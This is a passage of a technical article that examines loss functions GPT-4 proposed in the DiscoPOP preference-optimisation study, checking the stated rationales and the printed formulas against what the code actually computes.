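# Readable code and stated rationales of training objectives proposed by language models

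## What a proposed training objective consists of

A training objective, or loss, is the function that a machine learning model is trained to minimise. For most of the field's history, researchers wrote these functions by hand. Since 2024 they have also had language models write them. The language model proposes a new loss as a few lines of code, with some sentences on why it should work, and a training run then tests how well it does. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier automated searches looked for objectives in the form of neural networks or in small programming languages made for the purpose. Python code with a stated reason is much easier for a person to follow than either.

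Anyone judging such a proposal therefore has both the code and the stated reason to examine. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the 2024 study, was impressed by the reasons and wrote in its announcement that the language model's "thought" output "clearly indicates an intelligent thought and composition process". Two questions are whether the stated reason really explains the objective's performance and what a person overseeing AI-designed training methods gains from readable code.

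### How a loss trains a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a language model) that training adjusts. A loss takes the model's outputs on some training examples and returns a number that is lower when the outputs are better. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight went up a little. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

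If a model has a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², the slope of the loss at w = 5 is 4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves by 0.4, to 4.6. The slope there is 3.2, so the next step brings the weight to 4.28. As w approaches 3, the slope shrinks to zero and the weight stops moving.

Only the slope of the loss affects the result, so adding 100 to this loss raises the reported number but leaves every training step the same. For a similar reason, two different objectives can't be ranked by their loss values, so a search for new objectives needs a separate test of the trained models.

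### Preference pairs, ρ and β

The best-documented search of this kind concerns preference training, the stage in which a language model that can already predict text learns to answer in ways people like. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one of which a rater preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the central idea as turning these comparisons into an objective. A second, fixed model, called the reference model, keeps the trained model from moving too far from plausible language. It is usually a copy of the language model from the start of preference training.

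The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r in line with the raters' choices. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. A constant, β, multiplies the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the reward model. They started from the known solution of the penalised problem, in which the best model gives an answer y the probability

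π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The constant Z is expensive to estimate. But in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices between two options, the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and in the difference Z cancels. What remains is β times the log-ratio difference:

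ρ = log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

In words, ρ is how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. It is zero when training starts, because the two models are then identical. The loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for one pair is

log(1 + exp(−βρ))

With β = 0.05, the loss at ρ = 0 is log 2, about 0.693, and its slope with respect to ρ is −0.025. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 8 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 12. Then ρ = 20 and βρ = 1, the loss falls to 0.313, and the slope is −0.013. The pair still pushes the model in the same direction, but only a little over half as strongly. (For two answers of 200 tokens each, the word pieces in which language models write, a ρ of 20 requires a change of only about 5% in the probability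 of each token.) A pair on which the model has moved the wrong way pushes it more strongly, with a slope of −0.037 at ρ = −20. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters, since a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

The constant β sets how quickly the push weakens as ρ grows. With β = 0.5, the loss would already have fallen to 0.313 at ρ = 2, and the model would tend to stay closer to the reference model.

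Since ρ is a difference, it does not show whether the preferred answer became more or less likely. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 10 and that of the rejected answer falls by 30, ρ is again 20 and the loss is again 0.313. Training can therefore lower the DPO loss while making both answers less likely, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues pointed out in 2024 (recounted in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, 2025).

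Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that DPO and several other known preference losses have the form f(βρ) and differ only in the function f. SLiC uses the hinge function max(0, 1 − βρ), and IPO uses the square (βρ − 1)². Tang and colleagues consider convex functions, roughly those with a single valley, and require a downward slope at ρ = 0 so that training initially moves the model towards the preferred answers. Many functions meet these conditions, and nobody had tried most of them.

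### The discovery loop

Lu and colleagues used GPT-4, a frontier model at the time, to search for new loss functions. Their study is known as DiscoPOP, after the loss they singled out.

They began with a prompt that addressed GPT-4 as a machine learning researcher and asked for replies with three entries: "thought", "name" and "code". The prompt fixed the inputs of the function, which are the log-probabilities of both answers under both models, gave the value of β as 0.05, and encouraged references to the literature. It came with four known losses in code and their scores, among them DPO's at 7.8875 and the hinge loss at 7.88125. Without the long variable names, the DPO example amounts to this:

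```
rho  = (policy_pref - policy_rej) - (ref_pref - ref_rej)
loss = -log(sigmoid(beta * rho))
```

The study's code subtracts the terms in a different order from the formula above but produces the same ρ, named `logits`. The second line is equivalent to log(1 + exp(−βρ)).

Each reply from GPT-4 then went through unit tests, short automatic checks such as whether the function returns one loss per pair. If the code failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. In the published run log, GPT-4's code for a loss with label smoothing, a technique against overconfidence, failed because it returned one average for the whole batch. The repaired version passed the tests and scored 6.425, far below all four losses in the opening prompt. Tests like these can catch a wrong output format but don't check whether a loss pushes the model in a sensible direction.

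Code that passed went into a full training run, which started from a 7-billion-weight version of Gemma, Google's open model, that already had some training on instructions. Lu and colleagues took an existing DPO recipe, replaced DPO's loss with the new one, and kept everything else the same, including the preference pairs, β, the learning rate and the two passes over the data. A run took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips. Using the same settings makes the scores comparable, but it also favours losses that suit a DPO recipe over those that need, for example, a different learning rate.

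The trained model was then tested on MT-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 graded every answer on a scale up to 10. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with one another, but they cautioned that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences. The loop ranks proposals by fitness, which is the average grade over all 160 answers. One extra point on one answer raises that average by 0.00625, exactly the difference between the scores of DPO and the hinge loss in the opening prompt.

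Finally, GPT-4 received the fitness as a single number, along with a request for the next proposal. Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 objectives this way and listed seven that scored above DPO, with scores from 7.900 to 7.978.

They also tested the seven losses on tasks outside the loop: a second dialogue test called AlpacaEval 2.0, summaries of Reddit posts, and film reviews. The Log Ratio Modulated Loss (LRML), which blends DPO's loss with an exponential one, did consistently well on these tasks. They named it DiscoPOP, although its MT-Bench score of 7.916 ranked only sixth of the seven. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the LRML model beat GPT-4's answers 13.2% of the time, against 11.2% for DPO. DPO stayed slightly ahead on the summaries.

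The 2026 loops search over whole update rules for reinforcement learning, the procedures that turn an agent's trials and rewards into new weights. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write complete rules and gave each candidate 25 training runs across five control tasks. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) let a language model edit five components of a working algorithm. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 64 algorithms for training language models to reason.

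### Four claims in one rationale

A proposal's stated rationale is the text that comes with it. Even a short rationale can contain several kinds of claims, as in the first entry of the DiscoPOP run log. GPT-4's task was to propose a loss that would score higher. It noted that DPO's loss had the highest fitness so far and proposed subtracting a margin of 0.1 from ρ, an idea it took from support vector machines, an older type of classifier. It wrote that the margin could create a buffer and lead to more robust learning.

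| Claim | In the margin proposal | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What earlier results showed | DPO's loss had the highest fitness | The list of scores |
| What the code does | It subtracts a margin of 0.1 from ρ | Reading the code and running it on a few values |
| How that changes training | A buffer makes learning more robust | The slope of the loss, and measurements during training |
| Why the score rises | More robust learning leads to better answers | Reruns with and without the margin |

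DPO's loss did have the highest fitness, and the code does subtract a margin of 0.1. But the code then multiplies by β, which shrinks the margin to 0.005. At the start of training, this makes the slope about 0.25% steeper, which is too little to provide much of a buffer. The model trained with the margin scored 7.709, which was not an improvement.

Each of the four claims can be true while the others are false. GPT-4 could have misread the list of scores and still described its own code correctly. A reader may understand a correct description of the code without knowing how the code affects training. For example, someone told that a program "averages the loss over each answer, then over the batch" may not realize that this gives the tokens of short answers more influence on the model. In a worked example in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this averaging gives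 each token of a four-token answer a slope of 0.25 and each token of a seven-token answer a slope of only 0.14.

Training can also change as the rationale predicted while the score rises for another reason. A new loss might make the model more long-winded, and the judge might score longer answers higher. Zheng and colleagues tested judges for this bias by padding the lists in 23 answers with rephrased copies of their items. GPT-4 judged the padded version better in about 9% of cases, and two other language models each did so in 91%. Even GPT-4's smaller bias could produce a gain of a few hundredths of a point.

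### Rationale, reflection and post-hoc analysis

It also matters who wrote an explanation and when. The language model writes a stated rationale before the test, so the score can contradict it. The model writes a reflection after it receives the score, to explain why the proposal did well or badly, so a reflection will nearly always fit the result. Researchers write a post-hoc analysis after the search has found an objective, using plots and measurements that the language model may never have had.

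In the DiscoPOP run log, the "thought" entry often serves two of these purposes at once. For example, GPT-4 proposed a loss that shifts from the logistic to the hinge function as ρ grows, which scored 7.669, down from 7.856 for the previous proposal. GPT-4's next entry first reflects that the transition may have been "too aggressive", then gives the rationale for a new proposal with a squared term. GPT-4 had received only the score, not the training curves, so it could not know what the transition had done. Xia and colleagues' system stores the proposal, code, results and reflection as separate parts of a record, and gives the language model data from the training run before it writes the reflection.

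Lu and colleagues also analyzed the LRML loss after GPT-4 had written it. They suggested that a dip in its curve might catch preference pairs with unreliable labels, and they looked for signs of this in the film review data. Their explanation could be right about the loss even if GPT-4 wrote the loss for a quite different reason.

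## Working out what the loss code computes

Readers who start with the rationale are likely to see in the code whatever the rationale describes. It is safer to work out what the function computes first, ignoring the "thought" entry, the function's name, the comments and the variable names. GPT-4 wrote all of these as descriptions, and none of them affects training.

### A procedure in six steps

The following steps work for most preference losses. They need no training run, only pen and paper or a few lines of Python.

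1. Rewrite the code as a formula in ρ and β. If the code combines the four log-probabilities in some other way, write down that combination too.
2. Start from the value that the function returns and trace back through the code. Cross out every variable that never reaches it, and work out the range of those that do.
3. Find out what happens when ρ is very large and when it is very negative.
4. Compute the loss and its slope at ρ = 0, where every pair starts.
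5. Change β.
6. Change the other pairs in the batch, and then the size of the batch.

DPO's loss is log(1 + exp(−βρ)). When ρ is very negative, the loss is close to the straight line −βρ, so its slope is about −β for all pairs that are badly wrong. As ρ grows, the loss approaches zero without reaching it. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that only an infinite ρ minimises the DPO loss if no answer appears in more than one pair. Other losses reach their minimum at a finite ρ. At β = 0.05, the hinge loss is flat from ρ = 20 onwards, and the square loss in GPT-4's opening prompt is lowest at ρ = 10 and rises after that.

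In the fourth step, a negative slope means that training raises ρ, which favours the preferred answer. The slope's sign matters more than its size because Lu and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimisation method that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes. Doubling the whole loss therefore changes the steps very little, while flipping its sign reverses them. Size still matters when it differs between pairs, because pairs with steeper slopes affect the steps more.

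A quick test for the fifth step is to multiply β by ten and divide ρ by ten. If the loss has the form f(βρ), its value doesn't change. DPO's loss, for example, is 0.474 both at β = 0.05 and ρ = 10 and at β = 0.5 and ρ = 1.

### The LRML loss

With short variable names, GPT-4's code for LRML is:

```
rho  = (policy_pref - policy_rej) - (ref_pref - ref_rej)
w    = sigmoid(rho)
loss = (1 - w) * -log(sigmoid(beta * rho)) + w * exp(-beta * rho)
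```

The sigmoid function, σ(ρ) = 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)), rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at ρ = 0. The formula is therefore

L(ρ) = (1 − σ(ρ)) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(ρ) · exp(−βρ)

This loss blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential loss whose weight grows with ρ. All the variables are used to compute the output, and each pair's loss depends only on its own ρ, so the other pairs in the batch don't affect it.

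GPT-4's comment above the second line mentions the "log ratio magnitudes", but the code passes ρ to the sigmoid with its sign. If the weight depended on the magnitude of ρ instead, the loss would have a sharp local minimum at ρ = 0, and pairs would tend to stay where they started.

For very negative ρ, the weight of the exponential part vanishes and LRML becomes DPO's loss. For very large ρ, only the exponential part remains, but it almost equals DPO's loss there. At ρ = 100 and β = 0.05, LRML's value is 0.00674 and DPO's is 0.00672.

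Near ρ = 0, the two losses are quite different. The slope of LRML there has three parts:

- Raising ρ moves weight from the logistic part, which is worth 0.693, to the exponential part, which is worth 1. The weight changes at a rate of 0.25, so this adds 0.25 × 0.307 = 0.0767.
- The logistic part has a slope of −0.025 and a weight of one half, which adds −0.0125.
- The exponential part has a slope of −0.05 and a weight of one half, which adds −0.025.

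The total slope at ρ = 0 is +0.039, compared with −0.025 for DPO. As a numerical check, the code returns 0.846965 at ρ = 0.01 and 0.846181 at ρ = −0.01, and the difference divided by 0.02 is again 0.039. Because the slope is positive, training initially lowers the loss by lowering ρ, which moves the model away from the preferred answer.

| ρ | DPO loss | DPO slope | LRML loss | LRML slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
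| −20 | 1.313 | −0.037 | 1.313 | −0.037 |
| −2.37 | 0.754 | −0.026 | 0.786 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.025 | 0.847 | +0.039 |
| 1.44 | 0.658 | −0.024 | 0.878 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.576 | −0.022 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| 20 | 0.313 | −0.013 | 0.368 | −0.018 |

A pair that follows the slope down from ρ = 0 settles in a local minimum at ρ = −2.37. To leave it toward higher ρ, the pair has to cross a low peak at ρ = 1.44. Beyond about ρ = 4.8, the loss is lower than at the local minimum and keeps falling.

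Each part of the blend pushes in the right direction on its own. The Combined Exponential + Logistic Loss (CELL), another of the seven losses that beat DPO in the search, mixes the same two parts equally and has a slope of −0.038 at ρ = 0. LRML pushes in the wrong direction at the start because its weight depends on ρ and the exponential part is 0.307 higher than the logistic part at ρ = 0. Adding a constant to one part of such a blend changes training, unlike adding one to the whole loss. Subtracting 0.307 from the exponential part would remove the dip.

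Lu and colleagues give the same two turning points, with losses of 0.785929 and 0.87829, but label their positions, −2.3714 and 1.44012, as values of βρ. The code gives those losses when these are values of ρ. If βρ were −2.37, ρ would be about −47 and the loss would be 2.46. This discrepancy affects their suggestion that the dip catches pairs with unreliable labels, because they counted the film review pairs between these two positions.

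The paper also mentions "negative gradients" at ρ = 0 as a surprising feature of LRML. A negative slope there would be ordinary, since DPO has one. The code gives a positive slope of +0.039, which fits within the plot's vertical axis range of −0.04 to 0.04.

Because of its positive slope, LRML falls outside much of the theory of preference losses, including the family that Tang and colleagues consider. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which studies how DPO can make preferred answers less likely, assumes a loss that is convex and decreasing around the starting point, and LRML is neither. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) builds a family of losses from strictly convex functions and proves that the factor multiplying each pair's push is always positive. LRML's push is zero at two points and has the wrong sign between them. Guarantees from this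 literature therefore may not hold for LRML.

### Quantiles that do little or nothing

The top scorer in the search was the Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss (DBAQL). A quantile is a cut-off below which a given share of values lie; the median is the 0.5 quantile. In short form, the main lines of the code are:

```
moving_quantile = 0.5 + 0.01 * (sigmoid(mean(rho)) - 0.5)
w    = sigmoid(var(rho))
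loss = w * -log(sigmoid(beta * rho / 0.9)) + (1 - w) * exp(-0.9 * beta * rho)
```

The last line uses `w`, which depends only on the variance of ρ in the batch. Nothing uses `moving_quantile`, so deleting the first line and the two constants that feed it would not change any training run. A linter, a program that scans code for common mistakes, would report the unused variable. The words "Adaptive Quantile" in this loss's name refer to a calculation that has no effect, although Sakana AI wrote that GPT-4's names summarise the proposed concepts "in a surprisingly accurate manner".

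The Adaptive Quantile Loss (AQL), which came second in the search, does use its quantile. It computes the same `moving_quantile` and passes it to a sigmoid that sets the balance between the logistic and hinge losses, so a linter would find nothing wrong. But the sigmoid of the mean lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the quantile between 0.495 and 0.505. The code then multiplies the quantile by β, so moving it across that whole range changes the balance by little more than 0.0001. Replacing the quantile with the constant 0.5 would give a simpler loss that trains in practically the same way, with weight σ(0.025 − βρ) on the logistic loss and the rest on the hinge loss.

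This quantile isn't a moving average either, because the code starts from 0.5 in every batch and keeps nothing from the previous one. GPT-4 had little choice, since the prompt told it to define extra settings as constants inside the function and not to store them on the training object. A reader can check whether a proposal from this loop remembers earlier batches, when it is supposed to, by looking for where the code stores that memory.

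### Losses that depend on the batch

Without the quantile, DBAQL blends a logistic and an exponential loss, as LRML does, but the weight depends on how much ρ varies across the batch. At the start of training, every ρ is zero, so the variance is zero and the two parts have equal weight. The slope is then −0.036, which has the correct sign.

The code computes the "variance" over a very small batch. The model card of Sakana AI's *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*, a model trained with LRML on the same recipe, lists a total batch of 128 pairs: eight chips each process two pairs at a time and accumulate gradients over eight rounds. Each chip calculates the loss on only its own two pairs, so the variance is half the squared difference between two values of ρ. If the two values differ by 4, the variance is 8 and the logistic part has a weight of 0.9997. Once the values differ by that much, DBAQL is almost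 exactly DPO with a β of 0.056 instead of 0.05.

The blend has a side effect. The exponential part is larger than the logistic part, so the loss falls when the variance rises, and training can raise the variance by pulling two pairs apart. If one pair has ρ = 1 and the other has ρ = −1, the slope of the summed loss is −0.158 for the first pair and +0.098 for the second. Training therefore pushes the second pair, which already favours the rejected answer, further in that direction. Under DPO, both slopes would be about −0.025. The effect fades as the gap between the pairs widens, and testing the function on one pair at a time would not reveal it.

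PyTorch, the library GPT-4 used to write the code, returns "not a number" for the variance of a single value. DBAQL therefore fails for anyone who trains with one pair per chip, which is common when memory is limited. The unit test did not catch this, probably because its batch held ten pairs. Its error messages give ten losses as an example of the expected output.

With 64 pairs per chip, the code would still run, but it would measure the spread of ρ across 64 pairs instead. DBAQL's score therefore applies to the code run with a batch of two. The Adaptive Quantile Feedback Loss (AQFL) also depends on the batch size, because it uses the standard deviation of ρ in the batch. LRML and CELL do not depend on the batch size.

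### The misplaced β

The constant β keeps its usual role only if the loss multiplies ρ by β before applying any other operation to ρ. Five of the seven discovered losses don't do this: LRML, DBAQL, AQL, AQFL and the Policy Focused Loss (PFL).

In LRML, the line `w = sigmoid(rho)` is wrong because it omits β. In the quick test, the loss is 0.607 at β = 0.05 and ρ = 10 but 0.571 at β = 0.5 and ρ = 1, even though βρ is 0.5 in both cases. PFL also leaves out β, which amounts to setting it to 1, twenty times the value in GPT-4's prompt. Neither problem could show up in the search, because it kept β at 0.05 throughout.

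Lu and colleagues noticed the problem and wrote corrected formulas. Wherever the original code uses ρ without β, they put βρ/τ, with a new constant τ = 0.05. At β = 0.05 this equals ρ, so the corrected loss is the same as the one that the search tested. At any other β, it is a different loss. The slopes at ρ = 0 show how different:

| β | DPO | LRML, original code | LRML, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
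| 0.01 | −0.005 | +0.069 | +0.008 |
| 0.05 | −0.025 | +0.039 | +0.039 |
| 0.1 | −0.050 | +0.002 | +0.078 |
| 1 | −0.500 | −0.673 | +0.784 |
| 2.5 | −1.250 | −1.798 | +1.961 |

In the original code, the slope is 0.0767 − 0.75β, so the first push in the wrong direction disappears once β exceeds about 0.10. In the corrected version, the slope is 0.784β, which is positive for every β. The correction restores the usual role of β, but no value of β now removes the dip.

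The choice of version matters in practice. Sakana AI's model card defines DiscoPOP by the original code, without τ, while the paper's formulas include it. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training tool, still lists "discopop" among its loss options. The preference-loss recipes in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* set β between 0.001 and 0.1, with 0.1 for DPO. At 0.1, the original LRML code gives almost no push at the start of training, and the corrected version gives a strong push in the wrong direction. Anyone who reports "DiscoPOP" results at a β other than 0.05 should say which version they ran.

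Lu and colleagues tried nine values of β, from 0.01 to 5, when they trained GPT-2, a small, older model, to write positive film reviews. LRML trained normally from 0.025 to 1, but at 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15. At 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked, then fell to zero, and the model's outputs became invalid numbers.

It would be natural to blame the misplaced β for this, since Lu and colleagues warn that it can cause models to collapse or fail to converge. But they ran this experiment with the corrected code. The failures belong to the corrected loss, and its shape suggests a reason for at least the first one. The dip and the hill always lie at the same values of βρ, so their positions in ρ depend on β:

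| β | Bottom of the dip (ρ) | Top of the hill (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.05 | −2.37 | 1.44 |
| 2.5 | −0.047 | 0.029 |

At β = 0.01, a pair at the bottom of the dip would have to gain about 19 units of ρ to get out. This fits Lu and colleagues' hypothesis that the model was stuck in the dip, where it favours the rejected answers (the negative reviews in this experiment).

For the collapse at high β, they suspect a large slope around the dip and suggest gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. The arithmetic supports this explanation less well, because LRML's slope is never steeper than β in either direction, and DPO's slope has the same limit. Unlike DPO's, LRML's slope at β = 2.5 changes sign twice within 0.08 units of ρ, a distance that a single training step could easily cross. Whether that caused the collapse is unknown, and a run with clipping would be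 an easy way to find out more.

### Printed formulas that differ from the code

Several of the formulas in the paper are wrong, so a reader can't rely on them in place of the code. The version that Lu and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, still contains these errors.

| Loss | Printed formula | Code | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRML, first line in the main text | Logistic part has the weight σ − 1 | Weight is 1 − σ | At ρ = 0, the loss is 0.153 instead of 0.847 |
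| LRML, appendix | Exponential part works out as exp(+βρ) | exp(−βρ) | At ρ = 100, the loss is 148 instead of 0.007 |
| PFL, summary table | Uses βρ | Uses ρ | Hinge part reaches zero at ρ = 20 instead of ρ = 1 |
| AQFL | Sigmoid of (mean − quantile) | (Sigmoid of mean) − quantile | With a mean of 0, a quantile of 2 becomes 2.006 instead of 1.925 |
| AQL | Mean of the sigmoids | Sigmoid of the mean | Negligible |
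| IPO, the square loss | (βρ − 1)² | (ρ − 1/(2β))² | Minimum at ρ = 20 instead of ρ = 10 |

The third and fourth steps of the procedure make the two errors in LRML easy to spot. The main text equates its first line with a second, correct line, but the two differ at ρ = 0. The appendix formula would increase the loss as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly, which is the opposite of what a preference loss should do. The bracket in AQFL is harder to notice, because both versions look reasonable and differ only in whether the quantile moves slightly up or down.

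PFL also can't be written as a formula in ρ alone. The code chooses between its two parts by checking whether the trained model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, without using the reference model. At the start of training, ρ is zero for every pair, yet pairs that pass this check have a slope of −0.25 and pairs that fail it have a slope of −2, which is eight times as steep. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so a pair can fail the check just because the rater preferred the longer answer.

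When a formula and GPT-4's code disagree, the scores from the search apply to the code, which is what Lu and colleagues ran. The film review results, however, come from the corrected code.

### How LRML gets past its first steps

The biggest puzzle about LRML is that it works. On the first training step, every pair has ρ = 0, so LRML's slope for each weight is DPO's multiplied by −1.57, and the first update goes in exactly the opposite direction from DPO's. Yet the trained model scored slightly higher than DPO's on MT-Bench. In the film review data, more than 92% of the training pairs ended up beyond the loss's local maximum, whether Lu and colleagues sorted the pairs by ρ or by βρ.

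The code does show that the hill is small. For two answers of 200 tokens each, changing each token's probability by less than 0.4% is enough to reach a ρ of 1.44. According to Sakana AI's model card, the learning rate rises gradually over the first tenth of training, so the first steps in the wrong direction are small. All pairs share the same weights, and an update that lowers ρ on average can still raise it for some of them. If this moves a pair over the hill, its loss then favours the preferred answer with a slope as steep as −0.037, while the slope for pairs at the bottom of the dip is close to zero. The pairs that have crossed could therefore dominate the updates to the shared weights and move most of the other pairs over the hill too.

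Lu and colleagues measured how often each trained model favoured the preferred answer more than the reference model did, and LRML did worst of the four losses they compared. We would expect this if some pairs never left the dip, but it could also have other causes. We can't tell which from the code, because it gives the slope for any value of ρ but not the values that occur in training, which depend on the data, the model and the optimiser. Recording ρ for every pair over the first twenty steps would show whether the pairs cross in this way.

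Even then, it would be unclear whether the dip improves the model's answers, worsens them or has no effect. Lu and colleagues suggest that it might help by adding randomness or changing the order in which the model learns from the pairs. Subtracting 0.307 from the exponential part of LRML removes the dip but keeps the same two components and weights, so training this version on the same data would directly test the dip's effect.

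## Checking the stated rationale against the code

Lu and colleagues printed one complete run of the discovery loop in an appendix. It contains 18 proposals from GPT-4, 14 of which passed the unit tests and received a score. Readers can compare what GPT-4 wrote about each loss with what the loss computes.

A reader can test a rationale by turning each sentence into a prediction about the formula. If the objective is supposed to focus on hard examples, its slope should be steepest for pairs with a very negative ρ. If it is supposed to change over the course of training, the code needs an input that changes with time.

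The table compares the stated rationale with the code for each of the 14 scored proposals, in the order of the log. In the shortened code, `pol` is the trained model's log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and `ref` is the same difference for the reference model. `d_pref` and `d_rej` are how far the trained model has moved from the reference model on the preferred and rejected answers. `rho` is `pol - ref`, which equals `d_pref - d_rej`.

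| Proposal | Claim | Deciding code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | A buffer makes learning more robust | `rho - 0.1` | Shrinks to 0.005 and does almost nothing |
| Adaptive margin | Confident mistakes cost more | `rho - (abs(pol) - abs(ref))` | Many pairs get no push at all |
| Combined | Joins logistic and hinge losses | `logistic + hinge` | As described |
| Scaled combined | Logistic part counts for more | `2 * logistic + 0.5 * hinge` | As described |
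| Annealed | Logistic early in training, hinge later | `sigmoid(-rho)`, `sigmoid(rho)` | Depends on ρ, not on time |
| Squared | Behaves like a squared hinge loss | `logistic ** 2` | As described |
| Focal | Focuses on hard examples | `(1 - sigmoid(rho)) ** 2` | Focuses on borderline examples |
| Temperature | Better calibration | `rho / 2` | DPO with β halved |
| Label smoothing | Less overconfidence | `bce(beta * rho, 0)` | Favours the rejected answer slightly |
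| Decaying weights | Favours recent decisions | `0.9 ** [1, 0]` | Favours the second pair in the batch |
| PADLL | Less weight for likely outliers | `1 - 0.5 * (rho < 0)` | As described |
| PADLL with margin | Less weight for hesitant pairs too | `rho - 0.2 < 0` | Margin does almost nothing |
| Reinforced margin | Wider separation | `d_pref + 0.1`, `d_rej - 0.1` | Margin has the wrong sign |
| Certainty-scaled | Ties the loss to certainty | `logistic * (abs(d_pref) + abs(d_rej)) / 2` | Zero slope at the start |

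### Losses that would need to know the time

A loss function in this loop receives only β and the log-probabilities for the current batch, not the training step number or anything from earlier batches. Two of the rationales depend on information that the function does not receive.

GPT-4 wanted the "annealed" loss to use mostly the logistic loss early in training and to switch gradually to the hinge loss. Since the code had no access to time, GPT-4 wrote that it would simulate the change with weights that depend on ρ:

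```
loss = sigmoid(-rho) * logistic + sigmoid(rho) * hinge
```

If training goes well, ρ rises for most pairs, so the hinge loss does gain weight on average. But the logistic loss still has 99% of the weight for a pair with ρ = −5 on the last step, and the hinge loss already has 99% for a pair that reaches ρ = 5 early on. The rationale also describes the weights as linear, but they follow a sigmoid. Because GPT-4 left out β, nearly the whole switch happens between ρ = −5 and ρ = 5.

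The omission has a worse effect, which is missing from the rationale. At ρ = 0, the hinge loss and LRML's exponential loss both have value 1 and slope −0.05, so the annealed loss starts with LRML's slope of +0.039 and initially pushes the model towards the rejected answers. At the bottom of LRML's dip, LRML is 0.786 and the annealed loss is 0.785. Using `sigmoid(beta * rho)` as the weight would change the starting slope to −0.034 and remove the dip.

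The "decaying weights" proposal was meant to give more importance to "the more recent decisions made by the policy", that is, by the model in training. But this kind of training uses a fixed set of answers, so the model makes no decisions that could be recent. The code instead weights pairs by their position in the batch. In a batch of ten, as in the unit test, the first pair would have 39% of the last one's weight. With two pairs per chip in the training runs, the weights were 0.474 and 0.526. Shuffling normally determines which pair comes second, so the objective amounts to DPO with a small random reweighting. Its score of 7.872 was close to DPO's 7.8875.

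### Temperature scaling is DPO with a smaller β

GPT-4's temperature-scaled loss divides ρ by 2 before multiplying it by β = 0.05, so it is identical to DPO with β = 0.025.

The rationale presents the division by 2 as temperature scaling, a calibration method that softens the probabilities and prevents overconfidence. Engineers usually apply temperature scaling after training, when the weights are fixed, and dividing by 2 then does make the predictions less extreme. When the division is part of the training loss, however, the model can cancel it by doubling ρ. The loss now falls to 0.313 at ρ = 40 instead of ρ = 20. If anything, this encourages more extreme preferences, because it rewards moving further from the reference model, as any smaller β would.

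The code doesn't contradict the rationale here, since it does divide by a temperature. A reader has to know the DPO formula to see that the proposal only changes a familiar setting. After receiving the score, GPT-4 suggested that better-calibrated probabilities might explain it, although the loop had not measured calibration. GPT-4 then chose label smoothing to go further in the same direction.

### How a bug became a lesson about label smoothing

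Label smoothing replaces the target of 1, meaning complete certainty that the preferred answer is better, with a slightly lower target such as 0.9. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target t and the model's probability p = σ(βρ):

−t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

The slope of the loss with respect to βρ is p − t, so the loss is lowest where p equals t. A target of 1 gives DPO's loss, which keeps falling as ρ grows, whereas a target of 0.9 gives a minimum at p = 0.9, or ρ ≈ 44. Beyond that point, the loss pushes ρ back down.

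GPT-4's first attempt was close to this. With `bce` for the cross-entropy, it reads:

```
loss = bce(beta * rho, 0.9) + 0.05 * bce(-beta * rho, 0)
return loss.mean()
```

The second term has a minus sign in front of βρ and a target of 0. The two reversals cancel, so this term is 0.05 times DPO's loss. The sum is −0.95 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which has its minimum at p = 0.95/1.05 ≈ 0.905, or ρ ≈ 45. The code failed the unit test only because its last line takes an average, and deleting `.mean()` would have fixed it.

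Instead, GPT-4 rewrote the calculation:

```
loss = (bce(beta * rho, 0.9) + bce(beta * rho, 0)) / 2
```

The minus sign is gone, so the second term now trains the model to consider the preferred answer worse. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Adding the two terms and dividing by 2 gives −0.45 log p − 0.55 log(1 − p).
2. The slope with respect to βρ is p − 0.45.
3. The slope is zero at p = 0.45, where βρ = log(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20 and ρ ≈ −4.
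4. At the start, p = 0.5, so the slope with respect to ρ is 0.05 × 0.05 = +0.0025.

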